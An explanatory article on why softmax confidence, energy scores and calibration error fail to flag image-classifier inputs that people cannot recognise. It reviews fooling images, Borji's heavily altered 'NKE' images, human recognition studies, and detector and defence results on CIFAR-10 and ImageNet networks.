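# Why softmax confidence, energy scores and calibration error can miss inputs that people cannot recognise

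## How a classifier's certainty is measured and used as a warning

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture a label from a fixed list, such as "dog", and a number between 0 and 1 that people usually read as the program's certainty. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings are learned from thousands or millions of labelled pictures. They do well on pictures that resemble the training set, but they also label every other picture, because the list normally has no entry for "none of these".

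Engineers therefore want a warning when an input falls outside what the classifier can handle, so that a person or another system can take over. Three measures are commonly relevant to this warning. Softmax confidence is the certainty number just described, the energy score is closely related to it, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely the certainty numbers match how often the classifier is right. All three can look normal on some images that people cannot recognise. This happens because of how each measure is computed, which is easier to see by following a single picture through a classifier.

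### From pixels to a label

The picture is a colour photograph of a dog, 32 by 32 pixels. That is the format of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The network receives the picture as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the numbers in the inner layers are the picture's features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide a classifier after the last inner layer. The layers up to that point produce features, and the final layer turns those features into logits, which are raw scores, one per class. A logit can be positive or negative and of any size.

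To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the classifier has only three classes and that the photograph gets a logit of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

probability of a class = exp(logit of that class) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Here exp(5) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power 5. The three exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The classifier returns "dog" with a softmax confidence of 93.6%.

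The exponential turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave this as the reason softmax so often produces high confidence. In the example, raising the dog logit from 5 to 7 increases the confidence to 99.1%. The probabilities of the listed classes also add up to 100% for any input, whether it is a dog or a screen of static.

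The energy score is minus the natural logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the same logits, so a sum of 158.5 gives an energy of about −5.07. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed treating low energy as a sign of a familiar input and high energy as a sign of an unfamiliar one.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

Whether anyone should believe the 93.6% depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over a batch of images with known answers, so it cannot warn about any single image.

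Calibration error also does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, describe a tumour classifier that assigns one fixed confidence to every "malignant" verdict and another to every "benign" one. If the two values match the observed frequencies, calibration looks good, but the confidence does not help a doctor tell a true alarm from a false one.

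Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number T, fitted on held-out labelled images. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective at correcting miscalibrated networks. With T = 2, the dog photograph's logits become 2.5, 1 and 0.5 and its confidence drops to 73.6%, but the label stays "dog" because the order of the logits does not change. The method relies on later images coming from the same distribution as the training and held-out images.

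### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Detection research deals with cases where that assumption fails. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) draw images from a mixture of the two distributions, and the detector must identify which one each image came from.

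That leaves open how different a source has to be to count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work, and they offer one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. These probabilities cover pairs of image and label, but for image classification they reduce the test to the label alone. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, an apple or a mountain is therefore OOD, while a blurry dog is still in-distribution because "dog" is one of the classifier's labels.

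It usually makes little difference whether out-of-distribution inputs are defined by source or by label. It does matter for a photograph damaged beyond recognition, because its label may still be one of the training classes even though its pixels look like nothing in the training set.

### From a score to an alarm

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), which uses softmax confidence unmodified. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a baseline that later methods do not easily beat. Li and colleagues still counted it among the strongest methods in 2025, and *TriScore* (October 2026), a detector that combines energy with two other signals, uses softmax confidence as a point of comparison.

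Any score can serve as a detector once someone picks a threshold. To set one for softmax confidence, a researcher can compute the confidence of 1,000 ordinary images not used in training. If 50 of them score below 0.62, a detector that flags every input below 0.62 has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. The researcher then runs 1,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) images through the classifier. If 700 of them score below 0.62, the detection rate is 70%.

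In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) chooses the threshold without using OOD images, which is convenient because nobody knows in advance what kinds will appear. He sets it on ordinary images that he did not use to fit the detector, because a fitted detector raises fewer false alarms on its own fitting data than on new data.

A detector that flags low-confidence inputs depends on how inputs rank against each other, so the confidence need not be believable as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classified handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. That is far too high for images that contain no digits, but the confidence was still of some use as a warning signal because genuine digits mostly scored higher.

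The usual measure of such ranking is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random in-distribution input as more familiar than a random OOD input. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC was 0.90 for digits against noise. It requires no threshold, and Hendrycks and Gimpel show that it stays the same whichever group is called "positive".

FPR95 describes performance at one threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Accepting 95% of ordinary inputs is the same thing as flagging 5% of them, and every OOD input is either accepted or flagged, so

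FPR95 = 1 − detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate

The imaginary detector with the threshold of 0.62 has a detection rate of 70% and therefore an FPR95 of 30%. Liang and colleagues tested real detectors on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using crops from Tiny ImageNet, another collection of photographs, as the OOD images. Plain softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 34.7%, a detection rate of 65.3%. Their own detector, ODIN, applies a high temperature to the logits and changes the pixels slightly before scoring. It lowered FPR95 to 4.3%, a detection rate of 95.7%. Plain softmax confidence had a high AUROC in the same test, 0.953, even though it missed about a third of the OOD images.

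The literature uses "false positive" in two opposite senses, so FPR95 can stand for different quantities in different papers. Liang and colleagues call in-distribution inputs positive, so their false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts as in-distribution. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, call OOD inputs positive, so their false positive is an in-distribution image that the detector flags as OOD.

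| Source | What the source holds fixed | What the source then reports |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | 95% of ordinary inputs accepted | Share of OOD inputs accepted |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | 95% of OOD inputs flagged | Share of ordinary inputs flagged |
| Borji | 5% of ordinary inputs flagged | Share of unfamiliar inputs flagged |

For MSP on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 51.0%, and Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9%. The two groups used different OOD test images and counted different things as false positives, so the lower figure doesn't show that Hendrycks and colleagues had the better classifier. Some papers report the detection rate instead, as *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) does under the heading "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate".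 From here on, FPR95 follows Liang and colleagues' definition.

### Three kinds of input that are easy to confuse

"Unfamiliar" covers several situations, and a detector that copes with one of them may be useless in another.

Most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection concerns things that people can recognise but that are outside the classifier's label set. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes the conventional test as one in which the OOD images belong to categories on which the model has not trained. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may return "dog" with high confidence, yet it may give low confidence to a photograph of a real animal that could be either. Low confidence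 means that the logits do not clearly favour one listed class, and Li and colleagues argue that researchers have too readily treated this as a sign that the input came from outside the training distribution.

Other images contain nothing that people recognise, and random noise is the simplest example. Someone can also deliberately make a fooling image by starting from scratch and adjusting the image until a classifier assigns it a label with high confidence, even though people don't see the labelled object in it. Borji describes an early version that used evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies images and selects among them. Unlike the airplane, whose correct label is missing from the classifier's list, a fooling image has no correct label.

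Borji heavily alters a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, changing its pixels step by step and keeping the total change above a set minimum while the classifier's label stays the same. The result may look like coloured static. This reverses the better-known adversarial example, in which a change too small for people to notice makes the classifier switch labels. Borji calls the altered pictures NKE images, from "new kind of adversarial example". They nominally keep the photograph's correct label, so the label rule in *OpenOOD v1.5* would make them in-distribution. Borji regards them as OOD because they lie far from any natural image.

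Softmax confidence, energy scores and ECE can all miss fooling images and NKE images. Classifiers were already known to give unrecognisable images high softmax confidence in 2017, when Liang and colleagues cited this as a reason to build better detectors. Such images can also have low energy, since large logits are enough to produce it. An ECE figure from an ordinary test set doesn't cover fooling images, because the set contains none. Borji tested all three measures on NKE images made by altering CIFAR-10 photographs. With the false-alarm rate at 5%, softmax confidence and energy each flagged 0% of the altered images, while flagging at random would have caught 5%. ECE on these images was about zero.

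## Images that people cannot recognise and models label with certainty

Fooling images are older than the detectors described so far. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) introduced the name. The researchers evolved pictures by computer, using an image classifier's confidence to select among them, and hoped that people would recognise the results. The classifier gave many of the pictures near-certain labels, but to the researchers they looked like static or abstract patterns.

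### How the search works and how high the confidence gets

Nguyen and colleagues used two classifiers. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and was trained on 1.3 million of them. LeNet, a much smaller network, classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection. For each class, a program stored the image that had received the highest confidence so far. It then repeatedly picked a stored image, changed it at random and ran the new version through the classifier. If the new version scored higher for any class than the image stored there, it replaced that image. The program kept images based only on the classifier's confidence, so they did not have to look like the object to a person.

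One version of the search stored every pixel of an image separately, which produced images like television static. The other stored a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repeated shapes. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used such networks to breed pictures that people could name, so the method can draw recognisable things.

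On MNIST, both static and patterns reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the median for static was only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although the search found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it labels correctly is 86.7%, so a threshold on softmax confidence would have done little to exclude the typical pattern image.

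Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images using the network's gradients instead of evolution. These gradients measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the confidence. Using them to change the pixels and increase the confidence produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence.

AlexNet dates from 2012, so the result might have been a weakness of early networks. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the evolutionary searches on AlexNet and on two later designs, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It also tested a new and much simpler method, also called SPOOF, which starts from a black image, changes one random pixel at a time and keeps the change if the confidence rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

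| Search | Images tried per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, as in 2014 | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Patterns, longer search | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Static, as in 2014 | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Static, longer search | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The low confidence for static in 2014 seems to have come largely from stopping the search too early, since a longer search on the same network reached 99.9%. ViT-B/16 has the newest design of the three networks and was the easiest to fool with static. SPOOF changed only about 1% to 4% of the pixels and left the rest of the image black.

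### Second opinions and retraining

One safeguard is to check whether a second network gives the same label. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with pattern images. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both were more than 99% confident in only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to only 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet.

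Two networks picking at random from 1,000 labels would agree about 0.1% of the time, so these networks do respond to some of the same things. Many pattern images contain a feature of the class they are assigned. An image labelled "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and an image labelled "baseball" has red stitching on white. The search only has to produce features that separate one class from the other 999, so the image need not show a whole starfish. The search often repeats a useful feature many times, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the confidence in many of the images fell slightly.

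A second network with a different design would therefore detect most images evolved against the first. This check is much less useful if the person making the images can also evolve them against the second network. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three networks, and that average reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Retraining the network on fooling images did not solve the problem for MNIST. Each round added images that had fooled the previous network to the training set under an extra class, retrained the network and ran the search again. By the last of 15 rounds, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but newly evolved ones still had a median confidence of 99.15%.

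Retraining worked better on ImageNet, where one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when Nguyen and colleagues showed the retrained network 70 PicBreeder pictures that people had bred to look like something, it assigned 45 of them to the fooling class. This suggests that it had learned to recognise the style of position-based drawings rather than to tell whether an image contains an object.

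Gupta and colleagues found less protection when they retrained AlexNet in 2025. Median confidence for pattern images fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. The difference may be because they fine-tuned an existing network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a new one. Retraining ResNet-50 almost eliminated high-confidence static, and median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. But SPOOF, with three times as many tries as before, still reached 99.7% on the retrained ResNet-50 and almost 100% on the retrained ViT-B/16. This suggests that an extra class protects, at best, against images made in a particular way.

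### Photographs altered beyond recognition

In 2022 Borji proposed NKE images, which, unlike fooling images, are made from pictures that have a correct label. He defined them by reversing the condition for an ordinary adversarial example. In the table below, x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and y is the correct label. f gives the network's label for an image, and D measures the distance between two images, such as the largest change to any pixel.

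| | Ordinary adversarial example | NKE image |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the alteration | D(x, x′) < ε_s | D(x, x′) > ε_l |
| Network's label | f(x′) ≠ y | f(x′) = y |
| In words | The alteration stays below a small maximum, and the label becomes wrong. | The alteration exceeds a large minimum, and the label stays correct. |

The two definitions describe opposite failures. A good classifier should ignore changes too small to matter, and it should become less certain once little of the picture is left. Borji gives the example of a driver who sees a green light from a distance and then loses sight of it in heavy rain. The driver may slow down, but a car whose classifier still outputs "green" with high confidence would drive on, even if the light has since turned red.

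Borji's underlying definition requires the network to keep the original label on an altered image that people would get wrong or decline to label. A computer can't consult people at every step, so he used distance from the original image as a substitute and assumed that people fail once it exceeds ε_l.

Distance is an imperfect substitute for testing with people. Brightening every pixel of a dog photograph by the same large amount can put it far from the original, yet the dog may remain clearly visible. Borji himself warned in 2026 that distances of this kind do not reliably indicate what people see. An image can therefore meet the condition in the table and still be recognisable, and only a test with people can settle whether it is.

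The method's first results were promising, but they came from weak classifiers. Borji's CIFAR-10 network was right on only 61% of ordinary test images, and his MNIST network on about 95%. When he altered the digits in a single large step, they looked almost completely unrecognisable to him, but the MNIST network kept the correct label on about 75% of them. He put human accuracy on these images at 0% but did not measure it. With five steps at the same setting for the size of the alteration, the network kept the correct label on more than 99%.

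Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, arrived at nearly the same definition and applied it to four ImageNet networks. They took 1,000 photographs that all four classified correctly and altered them using one network at a time, called the source network. They tried alterations of sizes 8 to 80, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. At size 16 the outlines of objects were still visible. At size 80 the altered images scored below 0.01 on a standard index of similarity to the originals, where identical images score 1.

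At size 80, the source network still gave 43.5% to 94.4% of the images their original label, depending on the network and which of four variants of the method made the images. Its average confidence ranged from 67% to 96%. The method failed on some images, including one of a dog that the network labelled "spider web" after it was altered.

Each of the other three networks gave the original label for at most 3.8% of the images, and in many of the tests for none. They had recognised the photographs well while the alterations were small, so the low rates were not due to their being poor classifiers.

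This low transfer implies that whatever keeps the label in place is mostly peculiar to the source network. If a faint dog remained in the altered image, other networks with the same kind of training should detect it at least some of the time, but they hardly ever do. Nie and colleagues attribute this to differences in where the networks' class boundaries lie. They also suggest using the images for encryption, because only the right network could read them.

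Transfer to a second network varies by dataset. In Borji's 2026 tests, a second network gave the original label to about 97% of altered MNIST digits, 36% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs and 10% or fewer of altered ImageNet photographs. He thinks the altered digits still contain much of what defines the digit. A second network is therefore a reasonable check against altered ImageNet photographs if the attacker has not also optimised the images against it, but it would miss nearly all of the altered digits.

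### What people see in the images

Nguyen and colleagues, Borji in 2022 and Nie and colleagues all described their images as unrecognisable without testing anyone. The first large test, Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), suggested that people might see more in such images than these researchers assumed. Its eight online experiments involved 1,800 people in total. In most of them, participants were told that a machine had labelled the images and had to guess its labels. Several experiments used 48 of the pattern images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved on AlexNet.

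In the simplest task, participants saw an image with two labels, the machine's and one taken at random from the other 47 images. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Colour alone might lead people to choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a yellow-orange blob, so another experiment used the machine's second-ranked label as the alternative, which for the blob was "pretzel". Participants still tended to prefer the top-ranked label. Other groups chose from all 48 labels. One of these groups was not told about a machine and was asked only "What is this?"

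Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the machine. The two measures give very different impressions.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
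|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

The gap is largest with 48 labels. A person who guesses on all 48 images will match the machine once on average, so two matches are enough to count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the result this method would give for blindfolded participants. About 26% would get two or more matches by luck and about 37% exactly one, so roughly 45% (26 + 37/2) would be counted as in "agreement" with the machine.

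The observed figures of 88% and 90% are well above 45%, so Zhou and Firestone were right that people can do better than chance. But participants disagreed with the machine on about nine images out of ten. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on as many as half of the images.

Agreement also depended heavily on the image. One of the 48 looks like a chain-link fence, and people generally agreed with AlexNet in calling it one. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 others. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that for many of the remaining images, people were using colours and shapes to rule out unlikely labels, and they tested this by changing the alternative labels.

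Researchers showed participants ten of the images and offered four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, participants picked the model's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, one image shows a fluorescent orange curve that AlexNet labels "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". All of those alternatives were among AlexNet's 1,000 labels, yet it gave its chosen label more than 99% confidence for each of the ten images.

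Whether people see anything in static depends on how it was made. Zhou and Firestone found above-chance agreement for all eight of their static images, although they noted that a close look often reveals a small object-like shape near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues made new static images with a gradient method and asked people which of three matched a given class. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image. Agreement was also at chance for the static that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for MNIST.

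Zhou and Firestone conjectured that visible alterations that fool many networks would also tend to look like the labelled class to people. Dujmović and colleagues tested something close to this with 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People again agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives fitted the image. The researchers had first removed any images that plainly showed the labelled object, which will have lowered agreement somewhat. People agreed with each other more than with the networks, so they evidently saw something in these images, but it usually suggested a different label from the networks' one.

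The two groups disagree less about recognition than the titles of their papers suggest. Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably did not truly recognise most of the images, and that people would struggle to name the labelled object without some idea of the options. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog, where people see the resemblance without believing that the cloud is a dog.

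A task with a fixed list of labels cannot distinguish recognising an object from choosing the closest label, because it requires an answer even when the image shows nothing. Softmax likewise turns a classifier's best match into a probability, with no option for "this only looks a bit like a bagel". Someone who relies on the label needs to know whether a bagel is there, not just whether "bagel" fits better than "pinwheel". Testing recognition requires letting people name what they see or say that they cannot tell. In a small 2026 pilot with NKE images, Borji gave five people a "cannot tell" option, and their accuracy fell from 85% on the original CIFAR-10 photographs to 8% on the most heavily altered ones.

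## An experiment in which all three measures gave no warning

In 2022, Borji did not test people or standard detectors on his altered images. He tested both in a July 2026 preprint, which is the source of the pilot with five people. He also tested whether common defences against adversarial examples help.

### Making the images and setting the thresholds

The main test used CIFAR-10 photographs and ResNet-18, a common network design, which labelled 93.5% of the ordinary test images correctly. A second network of a different design, VGG-11, labelled 90.2% correctly. For each network, Borji took 200 photographs that it labelled correctly, spread over the ten classes, and altered each one in 60 steps.

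Each step tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network is from full certainty in the original label:

loss = −ln(probability of the original label)

The loss is 0 when the probability is 1. For a dog photograph with a softmax confidence of 93.6%, it is about 0.07. The program uses the network's gradients to change the pixels so that the loss falls. It then measures the image's distance from the photograph and, if this is below a chosen minimum, changes the image further until it reaches that minimum.

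The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Borji used minimum distances from 1 to 16. If the change is spread evenly, a distance of 16 changes every colour value by about 29% of its full range (16/√3072 ≈ 0.29), and a distance of 1 by less than 2%.

Any change this large might make a small picture unrecognisable, whatever its pattern, so Borji made a control for each altered image by adding random noise of the same size to the same photograph. Both changes are equally large, so if people or other networks find one version easier to recognise, the difference must be due to the pattern.

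He tested softmax confidence, the energy score and a Mahalanobis detector, which ignores the logits and measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, scaled by how much the features normally vary. All three thresholds gave a false-alarm rate of 5% on held-out clean photographs. When he set a related detector's threshold on the same data he used to fit it, it flagged 77% of new clean photographs.

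### What the detectors flagged

The table shows the results for ResNet-18. A dash marks a value that Borji does not report, and the 5% in the top row is the false-alarm rate he chose.

| Minimum size of alteration | Network accuracy | ECE | Flagged by softmax confidence | Flagged by energy | Flagged by Mahalanobis | Human accuracy | People answering "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
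| 0 (clean photograph) | 100% | – | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% | 7% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 63% | 11% |
| 8 | 100% | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 12 | 100% | – | – | – | – | 9% | 78% |
| 16 | 100% | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8% | 83% |

Softmax confidence and energy flagged clean photographs more often than images that had been reduced to coloured noise. Even if none of 200 images is flagged, the true detection rate could be as high as about 1.5%. ECE was zero because Borji counts the original label as correct, and the network gave that label with a confidence close to 1.

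The detectors could flag other kinds of input. Borji also ran them on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, which are out-of-distribution (OOD) for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Softmax confidence flagged 53% of these photographs and the Mahalanobis detector flagged 70%. On ordinary adversarial examples, softmax confidence flagged 0% and the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98%.

For softmax confidence, the zero is partly built into the method. Minimising the loss maximises the probability of the original label, which is the softmax confidence as long as that label ranks first. A detector that looks for low confidence cannot flag the result of a successful search for high confidence. The experiment shows that the search succeeds at every distance tried, even when little of the photograph is left. The network accuracy of 100% should also be read with some care, because Borji kept only images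 that still had their original label. This rule can have removed very few images, since nearly all alterations preserved the label.

The Mahalanobis detector catches these images, but it does not measure whether people can recognise them. It also flagged every image at size 1, where people did as well as on clean photographs, and nearly all of the ordinary adversarial examples, which look normal. It seems to respond to changes the search makes in the network's features, which occur long before the picture becomes unreadable. Another detector that uses the network's features, by comparing them with the nearest training examples, flagged none of these images.

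*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives a general reason why features can reveal what softmax confidence does not. In a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes in 767 of the 768 possible directions leave confidence almost unchanged.

Borji gives no detection rates for the noise controls, so we can't tell whether the search for high confidence caused the missed detections. If softmax confidence missed the controls too, the problem would also affect pictures that nobody designed to fool a network, such as those from a faulty camera.

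The results differ little between search methods. Borji compared four variants, including those of Nie and colleagues, at the same distance of about 8. Softmax confidence flagged between 0% and 3% of the images, depending on the variant, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them.

### How well people recognised the images

Participants in the pilot saw one enlarged image at a time and clicked one of ten class names or "cannot tell", without a time limit. No participant saw two altered versions of the same photograph. Clean photographs appeared among the others as attention checks, and all five participants passed.

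The pilot produced 260 judgements, including 40 on clean photographs and 106 on altered ones. Each altered size received between 12 and 23 judgements. The 8% accuracy at size 16 comes from 12 judgements, made up of one right answer, one wrong label and ten "cannot tell" responses. Borji's 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from 0% to 25%. At sizes 12 and 16 together, people were right 3 times out of 35.

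These numbers show that people do much worse on the most heavily altered images than on clean photographs, but not how much worse, especially at the middle sizes. At size 8 the interval runs from 16% to 58%. With only five participants, one person who readily clicks "cannot tell" can also shift the result noticeably. For comparison, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, collected 10,080 judgements from 60 people, ten for each image, in a different test of how people and networks label images.

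Borji puts the gap between people and the network at 92 percentage points at size 16. That figure overstates the effect of the alteration, because people already missed 15% of the clean photographs, while the network scored 100% on them only because they were selected that way. The 77-point fall in human accuracy, from 85% to 8%, is a fairer measure. It still depends on the "cannot tell" button, because people who had to choose a label would sometimes have guessed correctly, and Zhou and Firestone's experiments suggest they might have beaten chance.

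Because the pilot was so small, Borji relied mainly on other classifiers as stand-ins for people. One was VGG-11, which was not used to make the images. Another was a classifier he trained only on the outlines in photographs, since people rely heavily on shape. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy with the participants'.

| Minimum size | People, altered image | People, equal noise | VGG-11, altered image | VGG-11, equal noise | Outline classifier, altered image |
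|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean photograph) | 85% | 85% | 93% | 93% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 96.5% | 54% | 40% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 19% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 64% | 15% | 13% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 10.5% |

VGG-11 is a poor stand-in for people. It recognised almost half of the altered images at size 16, where people recognised one in twelve, but it did far worse than people on the noise controls. CLIP, a third stand-in, had the same problem. It is trained on pictures and their captions, and can classify images by comparing them with class names. At size 8, it recognised 66% of the altered images and 17% of the noise controls, compared with 37% and 44% for people.

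VGG-11 and CLIP both did worse on images with equal noise than on the altered images, and Borji concludes that the gap on CIFAR-10 is due to the particular pattern of the alteration rather than to a loss of signal. The human data do not support this, because people did about equally badly on both kinds of image, and Borji accepts that the pilot is too small to separate them. The pilot is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that people fail because so much of the picture has changed. The cause hardly matters to someone who relies on the classifier, because either way the network gives high confidence to an altered image that people cannot read.

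Borji also measured how much texture and shape the alterations remove. He compared texture before and after by how often particular shades of grey occur next to each other, and shape by how much the outlines overlap. Texture similarity, where 1 means unchanged, fell from 0.83 at size 1 to zero at size 5. Outline overlap fell more slowly, from 0.76 at size 1 to 0.31 at size 16. Some of the shape survives at size 16, but too little for the outline classifier to work from, and its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

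On MNIST, the second network's accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%. Borji tested no people on that dataset, and he treats the gap as a feature of natural photographs.

### Larger photographs and another network design

CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, so the result might not carry over to pictures of normal size. Borji repeated the test with ResNet-152, a network trained on ImageNet, and photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Softmax confidence and energy again flagged 0% of the altered images, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged about 100%. The photographs came from Imagenette, which has only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the test covers a small part of what such a network has to distinguish.

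No people took part at this scale. A second network, VGG-16, gave the original label to 12.5% of the altered images at a minimum size of 30 and to 15.5% of the noise controls. Both figures are so low that VGG-16 hardly distinguishes the two kinds of image. At the largest size, CLIP recognised 33% of the altered images and 61% of the noise controls, whereas on CIFAR-10 it recognised more of the altered images than of the controls. In large photographs, the alteration seems to destroy more of what CLIP uses than random noise does, but in small ones it seems to destroy less. Whether the same holds for people is unknown.

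The other extension replaced ResNet-18 with a small vision transformer that Borji trained on CIFAR-10 himself. It labelled 83.2% of clean test images correctly. On images altered to keep this network's label, softmax confidence and energy still flagged none, and ECE was between 0.02 and 0.04. Since the network was right on every image by Borji's count, an ECE of 0.04 means its average confidence was about 96%. Borji trained it with label smoothing, which discourages full confidence and may explain why ECE did not reach zero.

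The Mahalanobis detector did much worse on the transformer. It flagged 1% of the images at size 1, 14% at size 2.5, 33% at size 5, 41% at size 8 and 50% at size 16. Its perfect score on ResNet-18 therefore does not generalise to other designs, whereas softmax confidence and energy failed on all three networks.

Borji had also expected the transformer to recognise images made on other networks better than a second convolutional network would, since transformers depend more on shape and some outlines survive. Instead, from size 2.5 upwards, the transformer kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy than the convolutional network did, by 8 to 11 percentage points. Images made on the transformer were also the hardest for other networks. At size 12, ResNet-18 gave the original label to 13% of them and VGG-11 to 16%, while VGG-11 gave it to 50% of the images made on ResNet-18.

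### Defences against ordinary adversarial examples

A network that resists small malicious changes might also be less confident about images that people can no longer recognise. Borji tested this by creating new altered images to attack defended versions of ResNet-18, and counted an attack as successful if the network still gave the original label.

| Defence | Accuracy under ordinary adversarial attack | Label kept on the most heavily altered images |
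|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 11% | 99% |
| Random resizing and padding | 0% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 45% | 100% |

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It made ResNet-18 much harder to fool with small changes to an image but did not help against large ones. This is expected, because the training rewards a network for keeping its label when an image changes slightly, and it includes no images in which too little of the object is left for the network to keep its label.

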